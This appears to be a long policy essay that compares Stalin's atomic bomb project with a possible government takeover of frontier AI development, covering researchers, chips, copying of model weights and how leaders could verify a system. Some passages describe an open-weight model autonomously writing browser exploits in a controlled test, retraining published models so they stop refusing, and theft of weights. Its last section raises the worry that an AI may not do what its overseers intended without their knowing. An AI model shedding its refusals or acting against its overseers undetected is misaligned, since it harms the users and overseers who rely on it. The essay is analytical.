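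The economics favour a government that does only the last steps itself. Producing plutonium and enriched uranium took roughly four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money, and the state had to pay for it because in 1945 hardly anyone but a bomb-maker had a use for them. With AI, the expensive part is training the general model, which commercial customers are already paying for. A government that left that training to the companies would benefit from the customers' money and keep jhallard's loops running. To some extent this already happens, since Anthropic built custom models for national security customers before the dispute began.

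But the dispute was about those last steps. Anthropic was willing to supply a general model and objected only to two possible Pentagon uses of it. The company had trained its restrictions into the model, and the government could not remove them without either the company's help or the weights and its own staff who could retrain them. So a state that leaves the first steps to private companies still depends on them for the last ones, unless it learns to do the retraining itself.

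AGI also needs less specifically military work than a warship does. An army would still have to connect a model to a drone before the model could fly it. An intelligence service would have less left to build, because a model that can summarise a law firm's files needs very little further work to summarise intercepted letters.

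## Captive scientists and researchers who can leave

A government that wanted to retrain AI models itself would need people who know how to do it. Stalin's government could keep its bomb scientists by not letting them leave. AI researchers in the United States can resign and join a competitor, so an intelligence-run AGI project would be harder to staff than the Soviet bomb project was. How much harder depends on how well captive scientists work and how long AI development continues to need so many people.

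### How the Soviet state held its scientists

The Soviet Union stopped its scientists from leaving years before it had a bomb project. Pyotr Kapitsa, later one of the two physicists on Beria's Special Committee, had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, keeping his Soviet citizenship and visiting home almost every year since 1926. When he prepared to return to England from a visit in September 1934, officials told him he could not leave. The government built him an institute in Moscow and bought equipment for it from his Cambridge laboratory, but he could not resume research until the autumn of 1936 (Kozhevnikov 1991, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*). By 1938 Soviet scientists had lost all contact with their foreign colleagues. Contacts revived a little during the war, but a physicist who disliked working for Beria in 1945 still could not move to another country.

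A sharashka was a prison laboratory where confined scientists and engineers worked for the state. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the idea came from a group of specialists awaiting sentence in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in 1937, who offered to design weapons if the police spared them the labour camps. Inmates got decent food, a warm room and a mattress with a sheet, and they knew the alternative was a labour camp. The NKVD listed twenty of their weapons projects, of which twelve reached mass production. It had a strong incentive to make this list look good, but the twelve included the Pe-2, a working bomber of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000.

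Most of the leading bomb physicists were not convicts. They lived in closed towns behind barbed wire and could have almost anything they wanted, but they were not allowed to leave. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, "Ask for anything you like. You will not be turned down," according to PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*. The same page has the best-known story about how Beria handed out honours after the 1949 test. In it, those he would have had shot if the bomb had failed became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have got the longest prison terms received the Order of Lenin. PBS tells the story as hearsay, and it may have started as a joke among the scientists.

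Soviet leaders did not trust the scientists they were rewarding. Kurchatov wrote in his notes of a meeting with Stalin, Molotov and Beria that there were misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other senior physicists were working for the good of the Motherland.

### The German specialists

The Germans whom the Soviet Union took after the war are a better test of captive research, because they had no patriotic reason to work. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) finds that some of them volunteered. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had agreed with two colleagues in 1944 to go east after the war. One of those colleagues, Manfred von Ardenne, expected to help set up an institute and come home soon. Others went because Germany was starving and the Soviet authorities promised food parcels for their relatives.

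Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on uranium metal, had less choice. Two physicists in NKVD colonels' uniforms asked him to join them in Berlin for a few days of discussions. He did not get home for ten years. At 4:15 a.m. on 21 October 1946, soldiers surrounded the houses of many more specialists, told them to pack and took them to the trains.

The Germans bargained when they could. Hertz's laboratory equipment never reached his new institute on the Black Sea, because the authorities had sent it to Kharkov. He told them that with the equipment he had, he could only do the physics of 1900. The supplies soon improved. Beria told von Ardenne to build the bomb. Von Ardenne realised that if he did, he would never see Germany again, so he proposed that his institute separate uranium isotopes and leave the bomb to the Russians. Beria's officials discussed it for half an hour and agreed.

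German scientists who refused to work risked prison. The physicist Heinz Pose hired staff for a laboratory at Obninsk, near Moscow, on two-year contracts signed in 1946. When these expired in 1948, the authorities fenced the site and allowed the Germans out only with escorts. Two of the scientists, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, declared a strike. They seem to have hoped that the NKVD would send them home if it had no use for them. Instead it imprisoned both as ringleaders of sabotage. Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the camps, and there is little record of him after that.

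Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union did not need the captive Germans to build a bomb but got one faster with their help. Riehl's group set up the production of uranium metal, largely with methods and equipment from his old company. The chemist Max Vollmer's group designed a heavy-water plant that turned out to be inefficient. Max Steenbeck's group pioneered a new kind of centrifuge for enriching uranium, and other countries later built their enrichment plants around centrifuges descended from that design. The Soviets had taken both Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, who ran the group's experiments, from prison camps. At least one of the captives' inventions was new to the world, so captivity does not rule out original research.

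### Kapitsa's complaint about Beria

Soviet physicists could bargain too. In a letter of 3 October 1945 that Stalin did not answer, Kapitsa complained that Beria was rude and wrote that it was time for men like Beria to learn more respect for scientists. He argued that the country could not grow without such respect, because scientists would not always serve it with enthusiasm: "We cannot buy such people. The capitalist America can, but not us."

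Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November. He accepted that Beria held the conductor's baton but complained that a conductor "should not only wave the baton, but also understand the score." He wanted every administrator's order to require a scientist's signature before it took effect. Since he had responsibility for the project but no power over it, he asked Stalin to release him.

Stalin let Kapitsa resign in December. People later said that Kapitsa had refused to build the bomb, or had stood up to Beria on principle. Kozhevnikov doubts both versions. Kapitsa did not object to the bomb in his letters, and his threat to resign looks like a way of asking for more power. He wanted a single commander who had already proved himself, an implied criticism of Kurchatov, and a single approach to the problem. Kurchatov was pursuing several approaches at once, and he had a bomb within four years.

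The quarrel later led to Kapitsa's dismissal from his institute. Stalin wrote to him in April 1946 that his letters had "much to teach", but in August he signed the order dismissing him, officially for failures in his other work, on producing oxygen for industry. Kapitsa's son told PBS that his father and Beria were rivals, and that his father then spent seven years doing research in a makeshift laboratory in the country. This was light punishment by the standards of the time, since nobody arrested him. His departure did not stop the bomb. The project had other good physicists and an American design to work from, so withdrawing gave him very little leverage.

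Soviet scientists who stayed and made themselves useful had more leverage. According to The Independent, Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, could phone Beria and tell him not to exile a colleague because Khariton needed the man.

### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

The most famous claim about the physicists' leverage concerns a planned purge of Soviet physics. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, used Stalin's backing to drive it out of Soviet biology. Physicists at Moscow University then saw a chance to do something similar to their rivals in the Academy of Sciences, whom they accused of idealism and of grovelling to the West. An organising committee spent three months and 41 sessions rehearsing a national conference for 600 people. It approved the speeches in advance, drafted a resolution and printed invitations. The conference was due to open on 21 March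 1949 but never took place.

According to physicists' folklore, Kurchatov told Beria that the conference would damage the work on the bomb. In one version, traced to a colleague of Kurchatov's, Beria had asked whether to purge relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin then supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

There is no good source for that remark. In *We can always shoot them later*, a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history of Stalin's science policy, Baxter (2009) says only that Stalin "allegedly" made it and names no witness. In Lateral's version, Stalin says much the same thing to Beria on a different occasion, to get him to go easier on the physicists. Stories often change like this when people enjoy repeating them. The records Pollock studied give no explicit reason why the party dropped the conference, though Baxter thinks the reason is obvious,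 since there could be no bomb without quantum physics.

Kapitsa's biographer, Kojevnikov (1996), disagrees. He finds "no documentary support for this nice story" and several reasons to doubt it. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so his position was still weak. The party's Secretariat made the decision to postpone the conference, and there is no sign that Stalin or Beria took part. The minister of higher education had asked for a new date, 10 May. A propaganda official advised the Secretariat to postpone but left out the date, and the Secretariat, which had many other decisions to make that day, agreed. Kojevnikov suspects an intrigue by Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, who seems to have been in the room on other business. He also thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not banned any theory.

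Vizgin's *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) defends the older view that physicists used the bomb to protect their subject through the 1940s and 1950s. Some of Kojevnikov's own evidence fits this view. He notes that the accusers left the people who worked on the bomb alone, although the draft resolution attacked Lev Landau, a theorist who had worked on it. But physics had also survived ideological attacks in the 1930s, before anyone needed a bomb. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books attributes this to the courage of a few leading physicists and the lack of a Lysenko among them.

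The bomb probably gave physicists some protection, but the story that Stalin weighed their lives against the weapon is folklore.

### China's weapons scientists in the Cultural Revolution

Being needed protected scientists even less in China. Yao Tongbin, a specialist in rocket materials, and Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, had both come home from abroad after 1949. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that both were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of mass political violence that Mao began in 1966. Deng survived, but members of one of the factions fighting over the rocket ministry beat Yao to death in June 1968.

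Premier Zhou Enlai, who chaired the bomb committee, then ordered officials to list key scientists and protect them. The violence had already lasted two years. Like Khariton's telephone calls, the list depended on a patron willing to intervene, and no scientist could insist on being included.

### Why AI researchers are harder to hold

AI researchers do not need a patron to protect them, because they can go elsewhere. jhallard writes that the knowledge of a handful of people can determine whether a company is at the frontier or merely average. A researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. Many of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they care less about another million than about the mission, their standing and the problems they get to work on. California does not let employers bind staff with non-compete agreements,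 so researchers there can move freely between companies. Senior people at OpenAI left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety.

They also carry a lot of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down. A government could seize a company's code, data and chips in an afternoon. It would still not know how the staff choose the settings for a large training run, which jhallard describes as partly instinct and luck, or how they work out why an expensive run did worse than expected. Hiring the people does not always transfer this knowledge either. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors, with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by early 2026 it had still not caught up with the best US companies. Conscripts would probably do worse than these well-paid volunteers at recreating a top team in a new place.

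Many of these researchers are also foreign. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied the researchers with the strongest papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. AI talent migration to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. But the people who came earlier are still a large part of the workforce.

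An American intelligence service would have particular trouble keeping foreign researchers, because US security clearances normally require citizenship. In June the government's export order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's newest models. A US agency that took over an AI company under its usual rules would have to exclude many of the researchers from the work at the outset. Beria, by contrast, put captured Germans in charge of laboratories.

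The government could try to use researchers' immigration status against them. As jhallard points out, it could speed up visas for staff at companies that cooperate and slow them down for everyone else. That might move people from one company to another. But threatening researchers' right to work in the country could also drive them to leave, and jhallard thinks this might do more damage than seizing hardware.

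### What fear can and cannot get out of a scientist

A guard can check that a captive miner has dug his quota or that a captive physicist is at his desk, but it is much harder to check a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth the time. Most new ideas fail even when good people choose them, so a failed experiment looks much the same whether the researcher was unlucky, careless or keeping a better idea to himself. If the state punishes failure, captive researchers are safest proposing only what has already worked somewhere else.

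Captivity suited the first Soviet bomb project, because Beria's spies had supplied a design that worked, but it was less suited to getting ahead of the West. In the early 1950s Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, asked Beria why they were always catching up and copying the West. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three*, Beria more or less conceded that a free country with a market got better results. The physicist Lev Landau made a similar complaint, which was recorded in his secret police file. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) quotes him as saying that Soviet science had no place for individuality and that research areas were "dictated from above".

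A government content to stay a step behind a foreign competitor could run an AGI effort the same way, by giving its researchers known results to reproduce, but a government that wanted to lead would have no such results to give them.

In jhallard's imagined takeover of Anthropic, the company refuses to retrain its model until the government compels it to. The staff then take twice as long as normal to deliver the new version, and the officials do not notice because they don't know how long it should take. Even if a new board replaced the chief executive, it could not make researchers work 80-hour weeks or try their best.

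It is plausible that scientists who cannot leave do worse original research, but the Soviet record does not fully support this. Steenbeck's centrifuge and some of the sharashka aircraft were original work by captive researchers, and Sakharov did his best-known weapons work inside a closed town. Besides fear, Soviet physicists were motivated by a sense of duty, a fascinating problem and almost unlimited money, while the Germans hoped to earn their way home. Nobody can say how much each motive contributed. At most, we can safely conclude that captive scientists sometimes do excellent research, and that a state which relies on fear alone will find it hard to tell when they have stopped doing it.

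### China's travel restrictions

Researchers can also lose the freedom to leave, even at private companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was requiring people in "advanced AI work" to get official approval before travelling abroad. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that China has long held the passports of academics and of executives at state-owned companies. The change was to apply such controls to founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In April the government had told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and had barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

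In practice, many researchers hand their passports to their employers. The Next Web describes this as an exit ban imposed without a court, and says companies sometimes present it as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. Rules in force since 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad to work or give training involving technology that China does not allow them to export.

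A state can quickly stop researchers from leaving without arresting anyone or owning the companies. Kapitsa had a similar experience in 1934, but he lost two years of research because his laboratory was in another country, whereas the Chinese researchers kept working where they were.

These researchers are still much freer than the Germans at Obninsk. The reported rules stop them from leaving China, but no reported rule stops them from moving between Chinese companies, so they can still leave a bad employer. The rules are also hard to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek staff to several thousand people, and they may deter researchers abroad who are thinking of returning home. Damien Ma, the director of the think tank Carnegie China, said that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks". China also offers researchers incentives. In 2020 the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu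 left the University of California, Los Angeles, for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing.

It is too early to know how the restrictions will affect the quality of Chinese AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese models only 2.7% behind the best American ones, but it came out before the controls had spread so widely. If Chinese companies keep pace over the next few years, that will be good evidence that AI research can succeed without researchers being free to emigrate.

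The Australian Institute of International Affairs calls it unthinkable that Western governments would go as far, and it may be right about passports. But the US government could shut out foreign researchers without restricting travel, by requiring clearances for more and more of the work.

### Needing fewer researchers

Automation may weaken the researchers' position more than any travel ban. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company based that estimate on ratings from its own models.

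METR, an independent evaluator, got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it thought publication could speed up other developers.

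These figures matter because the researchers' leverage comes from being hard to replace. jhallard expects support, operations and finance jobs to shrink first, then software engineering. It is unclear whether core research jobs will follow. The last fifty employees may have judgement that no model can reproduce, in which case they would keep enormous leverage, or the number of irreplaceable people may keep falling.

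In the second case, the company changes in a way that suits a government. jhallard compares a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, and breaks under pressure, with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second lab looks much more like a defence contractor. Officials have decades of practice with contractors and know how to put pressure on an executive through board seats, regulation and personal liability. These methods don't work well on hundreds of researchers who can each resign.

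jhallard therefore thinks that, in the long run, the likeliest way for a state to gain control is simply to wait, and calls this "nationalization by patience". The government leaves the companies alone while they automate their own research. By the time it steps in, hardly anyone is left whose departure would matter, and it gets a company that is still at or near the frontier.

Even if fifty people remained irreplaceable, they would be easier to hold than today's workforce. The Soviet state had to fence in whole towns, but fifty people would fit in one building, and a government could afford to offer them almost anything. A model that can run experiments has also absorbed some of the skill that used to exist only in researchers' heads, so the project would keep that skill even if a researcher asked to be released, as Kapitsa did.

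A government will be patient only if it believes it has time to wait. jhallard thinks the political incentives all push towards acting now, while the researchers can still leave. An intelligence service that feared a foreign rival would build AGI first would feel that pressure more than most.

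## Scarce uranium, widespread chips and models that can be copied

A government that cannot keep its researchers might still control AI through the hardware. Controlling the material did much to slow the spread of the bomb. The US government published an outline of the physics and engineering, the Smyth Report, within a week of bombing Hiroshima, yet only five states had tested a bomb by the end of 1964. The main technical obstacle for other states was getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium.

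People sometimes call AI chips the new uranium. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, less well for running one, and not at all for copying one.

### What made the bomb controllable

Uranium ore is fairly common, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. A state that wants a bomb must either separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and barely heavier, or turn uranium into plutonium in a reactor and extract the plutonium chemically. Both routes require large, specialised plants that take years to build and are hard to hide.

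Even with the NKVD's mines, the Soviet project was so short of uranium in 1949 that workers had to salvage its first reactor's radioactive fuel by hand.

Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, so a government can forbid private ownership without doing much harm to the economy. It is typically about 90% uranium-235, whereas most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%. The main civilian users have been some research reactors and makers of medical isotopes.

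A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one bomb, and exploding the bomb uses it up. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so a state that wanted ten like it needed about 60. Its guards could weigh the stock to check whether any had gone missing.

### Training needs chips from very few makers

Training a frontier model is the part of AI that most resembles enriching uranium. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

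Very few companies can make the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but all four have them made by TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory used in the chips. TSMC and the memory makers need machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced kind.

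Money alone cannot quickly increase the supply of chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the binding constraint on new AI computing power that year, because more manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium. The Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but a state that loses access to ASML's best chipmaking machines cannot buy equivalents elsewhere. However, the important companies in the chip supply chain are spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. No intelligence service has authority over all of them, so control depends on allied governments cooperating.

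The United States and its allies have used that control against China, and US restrictions on advanced AI chips have been broadly in place since October 2022. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has had to build a separate manufacturing chain. Its large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

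Smugglers also get around the restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chips are much easier to smuggle than plutonium, partly because they have many ordinary buyers. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and customs officers can't tell from a box of chips how the buyer will use them.

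### Who owns the chips

Governments own a small and shrinking share of AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) classified large AI computing clusters as owned by companies, by public bodies (governments and universities), or by both. Public bodies' share of computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The shift may be larger, since companies reveal less about their machines than public bodies do.

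The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025 the largest known public AI supercomputer was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* puts its performance at less than a quarter of that of Colossus, which the AI developer xAI had built for itself.

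Private ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone held around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

These figures show who owns the chips but give little information about who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and the estimates count those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Chips listed under China belong to companies based there, not necessarily to the Chinese state. Governments can also rent chips from the same cloud companies.

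An intelligence service that wanted to build AGI would therefore start with few chips of its own. But an American president would have to persuade or compel only about five companies to get most of the world's AI compute. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, much as the Manhattan Project did with its AAA priority rating, according to Berg and Ho.

### Running a model and copying it

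Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. Larger models usually need a server with several data-centre chips, which any medium-sized company can rent.

Some of what people can do with this hardware used to require a state or a very skilled team. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Without human help, the model built web pages that could read files from a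 visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not get it to do the same to Chrome.

A hacker needs only a few copies of a model at a time, but an intelligence service that wanted to run one on a whole country's messages would need so many that it would still require data centres. Many people can therefore run AI for small tasks, but only those who control big clusters can run it for the largest ones.

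Copying a model costs even less. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers it learns in training, takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte, and so fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot alter or switch off the copies that others run, and users can retrain them to stop refusing requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

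So a few companies and their governments can decide who trains new frontier models, but nobody can control the use of a model once its weights are public. A developer can keep control of its weights only by keeping them secret.

### How quickly a monopoly would decay

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Even then, only one other state had the bomb, and private buyers have never been able to get one. A monopoly on a particular AI ability can end sooner, and many more people can then get that ability.

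The best evidence is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Slightly earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, and it is too early to say whether the gap is still closing.

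The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

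Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an intelligence service is the only organisation with a model that can break into a certain kind of well-defended network, and that the computing for each break-in costs $1 million. If open-weight models are six and a half months behind in hacking, one with the same ability appears in mid-July. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, then after *t* years it is $1 million ÷ 13^*t*:

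| Date | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Mid-July 2027 (open-weight model appears) | $250,000 | $420,000 |
| 1 January 2028 | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 January 2029 | $5,900 | $40,000 |

In July other governments and large criminal groups could afford the attack. By the start of 2029 a small gang could afford it, even at the slower rate. If the ability were general, with a four-month lag, the service would lose its monopoly by the start of May 2027.

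The example depends above all on developers continuing to release model weights. The measured lag is the time it takes someone to catch up and then release the weights. If nobody releases them, the ability stays with the developers who already have it.

The lag would probably also be longer behind a secret model. Researchers measure it against closed models that the public can use, but the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the answers of a closed model that is on sale, a technique called distillation. They could not do this with a model that only a spy agency could use. Six and a half months is therefore closer to a minimum for an intelligence service that keeps its model secret.

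The prices are also uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to real costs, and breaking into a network involves more than answering test questions. They also found that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors arrive, a premium that a spy agency running its own model would not pay.

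More importantly, the service would keep improving its own models while others caught up. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because new frontier models are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance. By July the service in the example might have a better model and pay less for the old ability than the newcomers do. A leader can stay ahead for as long as it keeps training new models, even though its monopoly on any one ability may last only months.

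The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, six months now brings as much progress as a year used to.

### Stolen designs and stolen weights

A state that falls behind can also steal. The Soviets knew what to build from the design that Klaus Fuchs passed on in 1945, but most of their work over the next four years went into producing the plutonium, and each further bomb required more.

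Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model has the finished product. They still need a server to run it on, and perhaps a replacement for the company's own software, but not the data centre that trained it. They can also run as many copies as their chips allow.

Stolen training methods are much more like the stolen bomb design. They save a project years of failed experiments, but it still has to find the chips for a training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of weights and of these "algorithmic secrets" as separate research problems.

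Stolen weights lose value quickly, though. If open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, stealing a frontier model puts the thief only about six months ahead of someone who waits for a free one. The thief also doesn't get the tacit knowledge needed to build the next version, except what the model itself can supply.

Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Developers can limit how fast data leaves their servers, so that copying a terabyte takes long enough to raise suspicion, and an intelligence service would presumably guard its model at least as carefully. But intelligence services have lost digital weapons before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. The next year, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one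 of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

### Could an intelligence service stop publication?

An intelligence service in command of AI development could forbid developers to publish weights, stop selling access to the best models, and keep all further progress inside its own data centres. We could then infer very little from the open-weight lag, because it comes from a period when companies were free to publish.

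Such a ban could work, since training is so concentrated. Outsiders would still have the models they had already downloaded, but these would improve slowly. Chip performance per dollar rises by only 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, so better hardware would cut the cost of an existing ability by a little over half in two years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would drop by more than 99% over the same period. Outsiders could add their own software improvements, but without large clusters they would struggle to train a rival model.

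The obstacle is that one government would have to stop everyone else as well. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, write that a US national project would have to stay ahead of other countries, bring in other developers at home and perhaps abroad, and keep advanced abilities from spreading. An American ban would not bind Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models. Washington could try to deny them chips, but they have kept publishing strong models under several years of export controls.

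Beijing could stop those companies easily enough. If both governments kept their most advanced models secret, hardly anyone else would have the compute to train and release comparable ones. AI would then be most like the bomb. This would require both governments to trust each other to maintain secrecy, or each to independently prefer secrecy to the influence it could gain by giving models away.

The US government currently seeks influence by spreading American open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as telling a security conference in August that the administration wanted these models to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". When a single company has withheld a model, its abilities have not stayed scarce for long. Anthropic held back its first Mythos Preview model in April because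 it was good at finding unknown software flaws, but developers have since regularly introduced models with similar abilities.

A service acting alone could therefore probably keep a lead of many months, and perhaps a year or two if its weights did not leak, but it could not expect to keep AGI from other states permanently. Control would be easier at home, where it could criminalize possession of foreign weights. It could not search every drive, but most companies would obey and many people would be too frightened to break the law.

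Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as low under a US national project and high if private development continues with little regulation. But they rate the risk that the world gets stuck with a bad regime as higher under the national project. On their view, closing the frontier would keep dangerous abilities away from small groups by giving more power to whoever runs the project.

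### What spreads to the public besides models

The spread of computing can also strengthen a government, because the devices people buy produce data about them that a government, or anyone else with access, can use. Phones report their location to the network, cameras send pictures to servers, and people store their letters and photographs with cloud companies. Uranium would have given Beria no such information about whoever held it.

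Open-weight models give everyone a similar ability to read and analyse, but not access to the same data. A citizen with a good model on a laptop can check a contract or find flaws in a program. A police ministry can run the same model on the whole country's phone records, which the citizen will never see. Concentrated ownership also helps the ministry, because it can collect data on much of the population by compelling a handful of companies.

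People can protect some of their privacy by running an open-weight model on their own computer, so that no company receives the conversation, but they have no similar way to stop a street camera from recording their faces.

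## How the people in charge can tell whether the project works

A state with enough chips, researchers and data could still build an AI system that does not do what its leaders wanted, and they might not find out. Beria had less reason to worry about this, because a test explosion would show whether the bomb worked.

### Beria at the first reactor

Igor Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and Beria came to see it a few days later. The evidence that the reactor worked was that the needle of a galvanometer, which measures small electric currents, had run off the scale. According to PBS, Beria asked, "Is that all?" He then wanted to go up to the reactor, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov told him that this was too dangerous.

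Kurchatov was right, but Beria could not tell on his own whether he was hearing a true warning about radiation or an excuse from someone with a fake machine. He could compare what the scientists told him with his spies' reports from America, but he distrusted those too.

Other officials also had trouble telling whether the plutonium was real. The physicist Anatolii Aleksandrov, who was coating the metal for the first bomb with nickel, recalled that a party of officials and generals asked how he knew it wasn't iron. He held a piece to a radiation counter, which crackled. Someone suggested that he had only rubbed plutonium on the outside. He told them to feel how warm it was, and one of them replied that iron could be heated too. He finally invited them to stay until morning and see whether it cooled.

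The test of 29 August 1949 ended this kind of argument. The bomb exploded on a tower in the Kazakh steppe with a force of about 22 kilotons, close to that of the first American test. Nobody could have faked that to flatter Beria or out of fear of him. The Americans soon confirmed the explosion, after one of their weather planes picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September, and President Truman announced it before Moscow had mentioned it.

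One explosion showed Stalin what he most wanted to know, that the bomb worked, and he did not have to trust anyone's honesty to believe it. It left other questions open, such as whether a bomb in storage might go off by accident.

### What a good score leaves open

Officials can check some of an AI system's work almost as firmly as they could check a bomb by testing it. A program runs or crashes, a computer can verify a proof line by line, and a spy agency would know whether its model had got into a foreign network. Officials can see these results without understanding the mathematics, so they could probably establish what AGI is able to do.

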